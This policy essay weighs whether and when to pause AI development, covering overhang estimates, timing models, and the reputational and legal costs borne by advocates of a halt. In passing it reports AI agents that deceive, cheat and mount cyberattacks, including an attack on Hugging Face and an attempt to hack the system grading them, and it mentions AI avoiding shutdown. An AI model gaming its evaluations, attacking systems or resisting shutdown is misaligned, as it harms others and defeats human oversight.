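Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI gains 10 points of ability a year, 6 from more and better chips and 4 from better training methods, and becomes dangerous at 40 points. Without a pause, that takes four years. Now suppose companies pause for two years, during which chips keep improving but methods don't. When they resume, the improved chips give them 12 points at once. The remaining 28 points take another 2.8 years, so dangerous AI arrives after 4.8 years, 0.8 years later than it would have without the two-year pause.

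| Two-year pause | Jump when it ends | Dangerous AI arrives after | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | None | 4 years | None |
| Starts now, only chips improve | 12 points | 4.8 years | 0.8 years |
| Starts now, chips and methods both improve | 20 points | 4 years | None |
| Starts now, neither improves | None | 6 years | 2 years |
| Starts in three years, only chips improve | 12 points | 5 years | 1 year |

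If chips and methods both keep improving, the jump cancels the delay completely. If neither improves, the world gets the full two years.

Dangerous AI doesn't arrive sooner in any of these cases than it would have without a pause, but the jump in capability when the pause ends can still do harm. If the pause starts in three years, AI is at 30 points when it begins and jumps to 42 on the day it ends. Researchers get two years with a 30-point model, but lose the year they would have spent with models between 30 and 40 points. If they would have learned more in that year than in the two years of the pause, the pause has left them less prepared.

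*Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that people who oppose a pause because of overhang risk are claiming that a side effect of pausing outweighs its direct effect. This is sometimes true, but they need to show it.

Estimates of the jump vary widely. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, expected the computing power a dollar buys to double every two and a half years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow about 2.3-fold during a three-year pause. A commenter on the post about overhang risk put the figure at 64-fold by assuming three new generations of chips in three years, each four times as good as the last.

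The commenter was too optimistic about chips, but 64 may be a reasonable guess for the total. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that the computing power used to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which also comes to 64-fold in three years. Chips haven't improved nearly that fast, so much of the growth must have come from higher spending. Investors might spend less if a pause kept new models off the market, which would make the jump smaller.

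A short pause by one company can achieve very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considers a company that delays the first stage of training a model by six weeks but continues its other research. He estimates that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

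AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for technologies that had stalled while their most important input improved, and then leapt forward. It found no clear example. A commenter on AI Impacts suggested that AI may be different because progress in most technologies is limited by the difficulty of the research, while progress in AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper.

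### Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire

In September 2023, six months after the open letter asking for a pause, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to push for one. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely.

Belrose first argued that alignment depends on trial and error, in which developers notice a model misbehaving, change something, and see whether it helped. During a pause, researchers could test their ideas only on GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought people could already align "pretty well". She compared this to the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers worked mostly on theory. She thought that work had done very little good and may have taught people to think about AI in misleading ways.

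She was also optimistic about the methods companies already used. Developers can read and change every connection in a neural network, whereas nobody can even observe every connection in a child's brain. Training adjusts the network's connections to improve its performance. She argued that if a model were secretly planning to kill people, training would almost surely weaken the plan, because the plan wouldn't help the model with its tasks. One of her readers replied that planning and gathering knowledge help with many tasks, so a capable model might also learn to seek power. He added that researchers couldn't reliably tell a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in situations like those it trained on.

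Her second argument was about the overhang. She thought nearly all the risk from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps, which would leave people no time to correct their mistakes. Governments could make the jump after a pause smaller by ending the pause gradually, but she doubted they would manage it.

She also thought a realistic pause would cover only some countries, and expected development to move to less careful ones. The least cautious researchers would go to work for companies elsewhere, perhaps without leaving home, and illegal labs would rent chips abroad. Governments outside the pause would invest more in AI to get ahead. Companies inside it would look for loopholes, for instance by building models with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that used them more efficiently. As other countries caught up, pressure would grow to end the pause quickly, making a sudden jump more likely. This is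 the problem of the careful and careless companies, repeated between countries.

Belrose opposed even a worldwide pause because she feared that an authority strong enough to enforce it might become a permanent tyranny. Better enforcement would therefore ease her worry about illegal labs but add to her worry about tyranny.

Another participant, Barnett (2023), feared in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a pause might never end. Barnett divided past moratoriums into those that were soon lifted and those that became permanent bans. Biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and a 2014 moratorium on research that makes viruses more dangerous was also temporary. Barnett thought a brief pause on AI would be much better than an indefinite one, which would probably do more harm than good.

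### What her critics answered

In the same debate, David Manheim argued for a pause on large training runs. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, broadly agreed with him. Both wanted an agreement among countries and international corporations, and thought it was urgent. Belrose was mostly criticizing a pause by a few Western governments, so her argument that development would move abroad doesn't apply to the international agreement they proposed, if they could get it.

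That condition was doubtful, but one critic suggested that a national pause could be a stop-gap that made stronger international rules possible. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap doesn't mean a global one will follow, and asked whether a national pause would be worse than no pause if no global one did. The question was fair, because someone who advises one government to pause needs to know what that government should do if no others join it.

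Belrose also put the burden of proof on supporters of a pause, since governments don't pause most new technologies. She published the essay on another blog as *AI pause will likely backfire (guest post)*, where a reader replied that most technologies carry almost no risk of catastrophe. Anyone who thinks AI carries a significant risk of catastrophe has already met much of that burden.

### How the argument looks in 2026

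The arguments of 2023 were about a pause at the level of GPT-4, and several of their premises no longer hold.

| Premise in 2023 | Situation by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers would have only GPT-4 or weaker models to study | They have agents that can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks |
| Companies can already align their best models fairly well | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and tried to hack the system grading them |
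| AI will improve gradually unless a pause disrupts it | AI has been speeding up sharply since summer 2026 by helping to build its successors |
| The major powers won't all join a pause | They still haven't, though the United States has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents |
| Chips will keep improving during a pause | They probably still would |

Belrose's first argument is therefore much weaker against a pause now. The attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to believe that companies have alignment under control, though it doesn't prove that training fails to remove secret plans. Her argument about sudden jumps is weaker if AI is going to improve suddenly even without a pause, because avoiding a pause then won't keep progress gradual. But it could be stronger if AI can speed up its own development, because companies might then gain more from the chips they stored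 up during a pause. Nobody has tested her predictions about illegal labs and researchers moving abroad, because no government has tried a pause.

The attack also changed Mowshowitz's mind about a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that until then he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, because it was too early and the tools for doing so were poor, though he would still have wanted them to move people and money into alignment.

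### Grace's answers to people who dismiss the idea

Grace had addressed several of these objections nine months before the forum debate. Besides a complete halt, her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* covers measures such as cutting funds, moving researchers to safer projects, and stopping one kind of research until people are confident it is safe.

She had spent months collecting reasons not to slow AI down, and answered many of them.

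| Objection | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody can stop a valuable technology | People have held back many of them |
| The whole world would have to sign a treaty | Norms, local laws and self-interest can lead people to the same choice without one |
| It is impossible to convince enough people | The typical AI researcher surveyed already saw a 5 to 10 percent chance of human extinction, and convincing about ten company leaders might be enough |
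| Regulators don't understand AI | They often slow things down without understanding them |
| A year or two makes no difference | Eight billion people get another year, in which politics and public opinion can change |
| AI research might never start again | This seemed so unlikely to her that she found it hard to answer |

Her examples of technologies held back are a good reply to the claim that progress is unstoppable. She writes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed half a million people a year worldwide. Concern about safety or ethics also slowed nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Cloning people might help a country compete, but countries have hardly pursued it, and they didn't need an explicit agreement to refrain. China imprisoned a scientist who edited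 the genes of human babies there.

A valuable idea can also sit unused when nobody is trying to hold it back, like solar power in Manheim's example. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed around 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace concludes that economic forces push technology forward less strongly than people think.

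These cases show that delays can last for decades, but not that delays are usually wise. Some may have led to a great many deaths. Human cloning was also easier to stop than AI would be, because no trillion-dollar companies depended on it.

In her answer about regulators, Grace compares regulation to interfering with a car, which takes much less understanding than making it run well. Limited understanding may be enough to start a pause, but ending one safely takes more. Officials who can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one won't know which kinds of training to allow first.

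She guessed that convincing the ten most important company leaders would produce a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. That guess has since been partly tested. By September 2026 the heads of the four biggest companies had endorsed a slower pace, but by December the delays they had made lasted only weeks.

Grace also took seriously the possibility that AI should go faster at first, because early progress might be smoother and researchers might use a delay better once they had more advanced models to study. She knew of no decisive analysis and thought these considerations could go either way.

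### Is it better to pause early or late?

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023. He compares studying the models of that time to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", but in September 2026 he called current models an almost endless gold mine. He now believes the risk could fall greatly if slowing down gained even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability, and companies used that time for alignment.

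AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) gives another reason to wait. Time gained late in AI's development is worth more because the danger is greater by then and researchers can use smarter AI to help with alignment.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a mathematical model of when to pause. It covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when AI can outdo the best human experts at nearly everything. Gan assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Those figures are not measurements but come from an example by the AI Futures Project.

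In the simplest version, the value of pausing for a month is

*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the fraction by which a month of safety research reduces all later danger, *A* is the danger still ahead, and *w* is the danger of leaving the current model in use for another month. *A* and *w* are in units that add up over time, in which a total of 1.386 corresponds to the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the start, *m* is 0.086, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.117. That lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

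When a pause starts later, the current model is more dangerous and less future risk remains for new research to reduce. From about month 16, starting a pause increases the risk. If stronger models triple the productivity of safety research, and half of what researchers learned early stops being useful, the best time to start a year-long pause is after about nine months. But Gan finds that waiting until then only lowers the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at the start.

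This supports the idea that time gained late in AI development can be more valuable, but it also shows a danger in waiting. If companies stop training but keep using a model that is already dangerous, the pause gives that model more time to do harm, so they would need to be willing to switch it off.

In the model, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company has more chips afterwards (the overhang) and gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster. This assumes that developing AI twice as fast adds no extra danger to each step forward. Belrose thinks sudden progress is dangerous because people can't react in time, so she would reject that assumption.

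Bostrom also thinks a pause should come late. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that successful superintelligence could extend this to about 1,400 years by curing disease and aging. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone, people gain expected years of life when

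(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true at any risk below about 97 percent. But waiting can still be better than launching at once if it makes AI safer. Bostrom's best delays are usually less than ten years, and for many assumptions he recommends moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

Bostrom's argument depends heavily on leaving out people not yet born. If extinction would also prevent thousands of future generations from existing, a long delay could be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk only slightly. He made that point in 2003 but sets the question aside here.

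### MIRI's case for stopping sooner

MIRI opposes waiting for the most useful moment to pause. Its paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a long moratorium may be the only way to get enough time to solve the critical safety problems. It suggests that the United States could begin with a short pause of its own, since most frontier development takes place there. It argues that governments wouldn't need a complete plan for the moratorium beforehand, because a pause would bring more political will and more people to work on one. Before agreeing to a pause, Amodei wants to know what people would do with the time, whereas MIRI expects them to work out much of the answer during the pause.

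Yudkowsky and Soares went further in their book that year and, by Bostrom's account, want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. That would deal with most of the overhang. In the invented example, it would stop both chips and methods, so the pause would gain its full two years. But it would require governments to control much more than a few large training runs.

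There is a good case that an earlier halt would have been easier to enforce. Belrose herself expected enforcement to become harder as training hardware got cheaper and smaller. Grace quotes Yudkowsky's warning that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others could too. If right, both predictions are reasons to halt before the hardware and the knowledge spread. Researchers in 2023 also didn't fully understand their existing models, so they would have had something to study during a halt, though those models were less useful to study than today's.

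An earlier halt would probably not have been easier to reach. In 2023 supporters had an open letter and a theoretical argument, and no company stopped. By late 2026 they could point to a real attack by AI agents, public warnings from company staff and agreement from chief executives that AI should slow down. Waiting has probably made governments easier to persuade, but it has also made any agreement harder to enforce.

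Even people who want to stop now disagree about whether a year or two would be enough. Lifland wants companies to pause research on improving AI as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international slowdown, but he thinks it would take many years to reduce the risk to a very low level. If he is right, it isn't worth spending long looking for the ideal year to begin.

### When a pause lowers the risk

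A pause needs to cover the developers who could overtake whoever stops. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading country with a rival six months behind. The rival gets about four-fifths of its early progress by copying the leader, so it would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A pause by the leader alone would therefore slow the rival too. But some national rules that make the leader's own AI safer increase the risk to the world as a whole, because they delay the leader at a late stage and let the rival catch up when AI is already very capable.

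If both countries pause, each has to be able to catch the other cheating. That gets harder over time because both keep acquiring chips. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's level, but after two years of pausing it would need less than six. An inspection system that took eight months to discover cheating and respond would be fast enough at the start but too slow after two years.

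What companies do during the pause may matter just as much. The figures below are for a one-year pause at the start of Gan's first model. The figure for serving customers comes from applying his formula.

| What companies do with their computing power | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Use all of it to serve customers | About 57% |
| Continue their usual small amount of safety research | 40% |
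| Move all research computing into safety | 15% |

Gan assumed that safety research works this well, choosing its productivity so that a year's pause would lower the risk to 40 percent, the AI Futures Project's guess for a different safety policy. But if safety research is useful at all, a pause in which companies only serve customers wastes much of the opportunity. Regulators would also have to make sure that work labeled as safety research wasn't making models more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish most of this work, so that any company using it to get ahead would also help its competitors.

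Finally, companies must not use everything they have stored up as soon as the pause ends. The figures in the table apply if companies return to their old pace and use the extra chips for other things. In a scenario with a similar pause that begins six weeks later, companies devote their usual share of a much larger stock of chips to making AI more capable, and the risk is 20 percent instead of 15.

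Biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA by replacing it with guidelines that still prohibited certain experiments. Governments could similarly end a pause on AI by allowing the safest kinds of training first. MIRI would lift its proposed moratorium only when humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced AI wouldn't cause a catastrophe. But nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so governments would find it hard to tell when they had waited long enough.

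## What blunt advice costs the people who give it

An adviser who tells a government or a company to stop AI development may damage her position, whether the advice lowers or raises the risk. Officials may stop meeting her, and if no disaster comes, they may stop trusting her. Colleagues who prefer a gentler approach may keep their distance. She may also make enemies who have money and lawyers. To avoid these losses, many people who worry about AI ask for less than they want.

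### The quarrel about hiding beliefs

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signs himself Gabe attacked the habit of hiding one's wish for AGI development to stop. They had met many people who wanted it to stop but thought this was infeasible. These people asked for something milder and kept quiet about what they wanted so that they would still get a hearing.

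Leahy and Gabe call this lying and think it defeats itself, because the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme, depends on what respectable people say. They remind anyone who feels stuck inside it that "YOU ARE the Overton window." Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, the kind of safety policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023. ARC, a research group that promoted such policies, called them a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe say people then repeatedly told them that they were a minority even among those worried about AI.

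A made-up example shows how one adviser's caution can keep others silent. Ten advisers all privately want AI development to stop. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak if one other person has, the third if two have, and so on, so all ten speak. If the second adviser becomes slightly more cautious and waits for two others, only the first speaks, and she looks like a crank.

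The replies to the essay contain much of the case for moderation. One reader pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15. Another said that many of the people under attack weren't hiding anything, because they really thought milder policies could make AI fairly safe. He thought that good scaling policies, enforced by a regulator, could bring the risk below 5 percent.

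A third reader wanted people to state the danger plainly without calling for a pause. He thought climate scientists had helped their cause by saying that climate change was real, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt that cause.

Leahy and Gabe lost some goodwill over the essay. In the most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected to their use of the word "lying" and took no position on whether AI development should stop. The two had wanted allies to speak up, but many argued about the definition of a lie instead.

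### What officials do with an awkward adviser

Another reader, who had talked to people working on AI policy while evaluating grants, explained why they were so careful. Congressional staff have little time, so they judge a proposal partly by who brings it. Suppose enthusiastic newcomers ask for a licensing system and show that they don't understand Congress. The staff are polite in the meeting but laugh about it afterward. When a more experienced group proposes much the same system six months later, the staff already consider the idea silly. People in Washington call this poisoning the well, and it means that a clumsy adviser can lose other people's access as well as her own.

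He believed this effect was real, but his only evidence that bluntness in particular hurt the speaker was a second-hand story about someone in Washington who lost standing after admitting to serious worry about superintelligence. He also thought advisers had become too cautious. Those who expected AI to transform the world within a few years were talking to officials about biological weapons, because that danger sounded more plausible.

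Another participant gave an example from a Senate hearing, where Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a think tank, how much risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know, then recommended standards, audits and tracking of computing power. The participant thought this greatly understated Matheny's real views. Someone else replied that it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie, but either way, Peters didn't learn how worried to be.

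Anthropic's dealings with the Trump administration show that a company can lose some access and get it back. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, publicly accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. That December, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reported that Amodei had met administration officials and senators from both parties to repair the relationship. But Anthropic had things to offer the government. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) mentions a $200 million defense agreement and the use of Anthropic's models on classified networks. A nonprofit that advises the government to stop AI has no product that the government needs, so it might find it harder to regain access.

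### When the disaster is late

An adviser can also lose credibility when no catastrophe happens. How much she should lose depends on what she predicted. Suppose an official thinks an adviser and a skeptic are equally likely to be right. The skeptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next five years at 1 percent, and five years pass without one. The table applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to invented forecasts.

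| What the adviser predicted | Chance the official should now give that she was right |
|---|---|
| A 90 percent chance within five years | 9 percent |
| A 50 percent chance within five years | 34 percent |
| A 10 percent chance within five years | 48 percent |
| Catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence, with no date | 50 percent, if nobody has built it |

An adviser who gave a disaster a 10 percent chance has hardly been wrong if it doesn't happen, but a busy official may only remember that she predicted one. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives no date. It can't miss a deadline, but an official may find it hard to take seriously for the same reason.

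It is still hard to tell how much credibility people lose by giving blunt advice, because AI has been getting more alarming since 2023. If progress had stalled in 2024, the same warnings might have made the people who gave them look ridiculous. The reader who described poisoned wells suspected that people who lose credibility for strange predictions regain it when the predictions start to look right, though he wasn't sure politics works like that. By September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz, who had called for doing everything possible to unleash competition with China, was calling the risk "scary as hell".

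### Soares's case for courage

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argued that advisers were giving up influence for nothing. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest claim they made was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

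Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem plainly, without being rude or pretending to be certain. He dislikes it when people who believe the chance of extinction is large argue that even a tiny chance deserves attention because the stakes are so high. One of his readers had noticed that this argument annoyed people on other blogs, who thought it was a trick.

Soares and Yudkowsky answer the moderates directly in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* (Soares), an online supplement to their book. They give four reasons for thinking that softer messages won't work:

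- People notice when an adviser is arguing about something she considers secondary, and then trust her less.
- Officials often take frank talk about superintelligence better than talk about AI-generated fake videos.
- Rules against fake videos or AI-assisted terrorism won't stop a company from building superintelligence.
- There may not be time to start with familiar problems and work up to extinction over many years.

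The third reason seems the strongest, because it holds even if officials like the softer message. California's 2025 law SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. It is a success for moderation, but a company can obey it and still build superintelligence.

For the second reason, Soares relies mostly on how people responded to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one had no time, and one gave a qualified statement. The last was Jack Shanahan, a retired general, who said he was skeptical that AI was heading towards human extinction. This much praise is striking for a book with that title, but the sample is tiny, and praising a book is much easier than voting to shut down an industry. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment.

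### Do powerful people act on what they hear?

Soares and his critics disagree most clearly about SB 1047, the California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say much more about extinction and to propose rules that would prevent it. A friend who helped write the bill concluded from the veto that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid. He noticed that politicians such as JD Vance described regulation as a way for big companies to keep out competitors. He found that view understandable, since nobody who really expected everyone to die would ask for annual safety reports. He admits that the veto fits either explanation.

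Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked which opponents of the bill would have supported it if it had been stronger. AI companies and investors had lobbied against it, and a stricter bill would have given them more to attack. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation.

The candid side assumes that powerful people act mainly on what they are told. On this view, they haven't stopped AI because nobody has explained the danger to them properly, and an adviser who softens the message is withholding what they need. The moderates think convenience is the main influence. They expect an official who would lose donors or look foolish by supporting a halt to find a reason not to, so they think it is better to ask him for something he can do without much harm to himself.

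Soares's own evidence suggests that belief and convenience both matter. Some members of Congress praised the book to him in private, but none would endorse it publicly. They had apparently taken in the message and still did what was convenient. Musk tells a similar story about Obama, who supposedly understood the danger and did nothing.

Shlegeris thinks almost all of the change in Washington's opinion came from AI becoming more capable. Soares answers that staff there had been receptive since the summer of 2023, and that blunt people had spent years explaining the problem to them. He also thinks stories about AI cheating or avoiding being shut down changed opinion at least as much as its growing abilities did. On the whole, later events favor Shlegeris. In February 2025 Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". Officials who had dismissed such fears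 reconsidered after seeing a new frontier model, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

If officials are persuaded mostly by events, the adviser's words may matter most just after something frightening happens, when officials want to know what it means. She then needs them to remember that she had already described the danger. An adviser who had talked only about bioterrorism would have had less to say when AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

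Some people have a different reason for not saying "stop". One of Soares's readers, who started from the 25 percent estimate of doom, thought a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse. He compared it to Iranian leftists who said the Shah's rule had to end. They were right in a sense, but a great deal depended on how it ended. He could be completely candid and still not tell anyone simply to stop.

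### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that he also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. Clark called the attack perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, as Nolan (2025) describes in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

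Sacks is right that a safety rule can burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose a rule costs every AI company $10 million a year, an invented figure. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $7 billion, so the rule would take about 0.14 percent of it. A company with $50 million in annual revenue would lose 20 percent.

Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. A company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to propose that. The exemption doesn't fully answer the charge, because a start-up has to pass $500 million to become a serious rival, and a rule that costs $10 million to comply with would then take 2 percent of its revenue. Still, that is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

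Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left his White House post. Amodei replied publicly that a regulation's effect depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Sacks then argued that a regulatory agency would leave AI models waiting for approval while China went ahead. Kahn sides with Amodei. He writes that restaurant chains probably find it easier than small restaurants to follow safety rules, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and its residents are better off with the rules.

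The charge of self-interest fits some of this advice better than the rest. Yudkowsky's institute sells nothing and wants the whole industry to stop, which would ruin Anthropic along with every other AI company. A temporary pause is more suspicious when the leading company proposes it, because that company could keep selling the best model while no competitor overtook it. Independent advisers suffer from this suspicion too.

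### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas on nonprofits that had criticized it. Krietzberg (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, received two, one addressed to Encode and one to him. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin says OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also asked who funded Encode and whether it had any contact with Elon Musk.

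Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of a watchdog called The Midas Project, received similar demands. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas. Many had objected to OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit business, which regulators in California and Delaware were about to decide on.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were a routine part of Musk's lawsuit against the company. Encode had taken Musk's side early in that case, and OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were backing its critics. He also said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53. Calvin said Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff. Johnston said that if asked about money from Musk, he would happily have answered that he had none but wished he did.

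OpenAI had some reason to suspect Musk, who was suing it and owned a rival. That would justify asking about his money, but it doesn't obviously justify asking a one-man organization for everything it had written to journalists and lawmakers. Joshua Achiam, who led a team at OpenAI concerned with its mission, agreed that Musk was out to get the company but wrote, "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career", that the tactics didn't seem great and could make OpenAI "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

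The subpoenas did some harm even without a court ruling against anyone. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of the news coverage. This is his own account, but a tiny group can't easily continue without insurance, while OpenAI can keep paying lawyers.

Encode and The Midas Project had asked for transparency and challenged a corporate restructuring, which are moderate things to do. They got into trouble because they threatened something OpenAI badly wanted when regulators might have listened to them, not because they gave blunt advice to stop. If that is what provokes a company, a moderate critic with influence is in more danger than a radical whom everyone ignores. Politicians face similar pressure. Silicon Valley executives and investors had put more than $100 million into pro-AI political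 groups by then, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*.

### Are the warnings free advertising?

Some critics of the industry, including the journalist Brian Merchant, argue that talk of extinction helps sell AI. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Others object that such talk distracts from people AI is already harming, such as women humiliated by fake sexual images.

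Warnings have certainly attracted some founders and investors to AI, but they are probably not good advertising in general, since investors also complain about them. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI, which he said was feeding opposition to data centers and making business difficult. According to Kahn, Amodei replied that the dislike came from a lack of trust, and that AI companies hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised. Warnings might impress corporate customers while frightening voters, so Merchant and Baker could both be partly right, though neither complaint is evidence about whether the warnings are true.

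Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about distraction in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout. The experiments measured only what individuals thought after reading headlines, and a legislature with time for one AI bill might still have to choose between addressing catastrophic risks and present harms.

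### What the public thinks of extinction and bans

Many Americans say they would support stopping superintelligence. MIT AI Alignment cites a 2024 survey in which 63 percent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. In an October 2025 Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 American adults, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute campaigns for such limits, and many respondents had probably not thought about the question before, but the two results are similar.

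The same public doesn't treat extinction as urgent. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, from April 2026, describes a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic in which existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Job losses, cyberattacks and mass surveillance ranked much higher. An NBC poll found that voters viewed AI even less favorably, on balance, than they viewed the immigration agency ICE.

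So people may agree with a ban when a pollster suggests it, but that doesn't mean they will vote for a politician because she supports one. These polls give an adviser little reason to fear that a call to stop will disgust the public, but they don't show that it wins anyone over. To find that out, researchers would have to give some people a blunt call for a halt and others a milder request, then compare how much each group trusted the speaker and what it was willing to do. The headline experiments came closest, but they measured worry about AI rather than support for a pause or trust in the people giving the warning.

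### Speaking to experts before the public

Transformer argues that the AI safety movement's real mistake was sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition. For years it worked through researchers, executives and officials, partly because it feared publicity would start a race. The article concedes that this fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's bestseller helped inspire OpenAI. But the movement's absence from public life left room for lobbyists, populists and a few violent people.

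In March 2026 a protest outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. Many people with no apparent interest in superintelligence celebrated it online.

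The attack damaged a group that hadn't encouraged it, and blunt advisers face the same risk. The Center for AI Safety had already parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, when recordings surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would want to shut the companies down. But Transformer argues that decades of dire warnings about climate change haven't produced comparable violence against oil executives, and that political organizing gives angry people something better to do.

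Sherman now wants advocates to approach parents, office workers and people who live near planned data centers. Alex McCoy, an organizer at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that Congress will pass some AI legislation anyway, and that the people who take part will shape it. The commentator Anton Leicht thinks a movement that tried to cover every issue would drop extinction risk from its demands. In his view, the field's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and a badly run movement could lose both.

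This plan for a coalition shares something with both sides of the quarrel about candor. Like the moderates, Sherman would start with jobs and children, but like Soares, he would tell people that the companies are building something they can't control. Yudkowsky and Soares have also turned towards the public. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices, and in March Soares spoke at the protest. Their bluntness evidently didn't keep them from meeting Sanders, who already wanted to rein in billionaires and had less to lose by listening than most senators.

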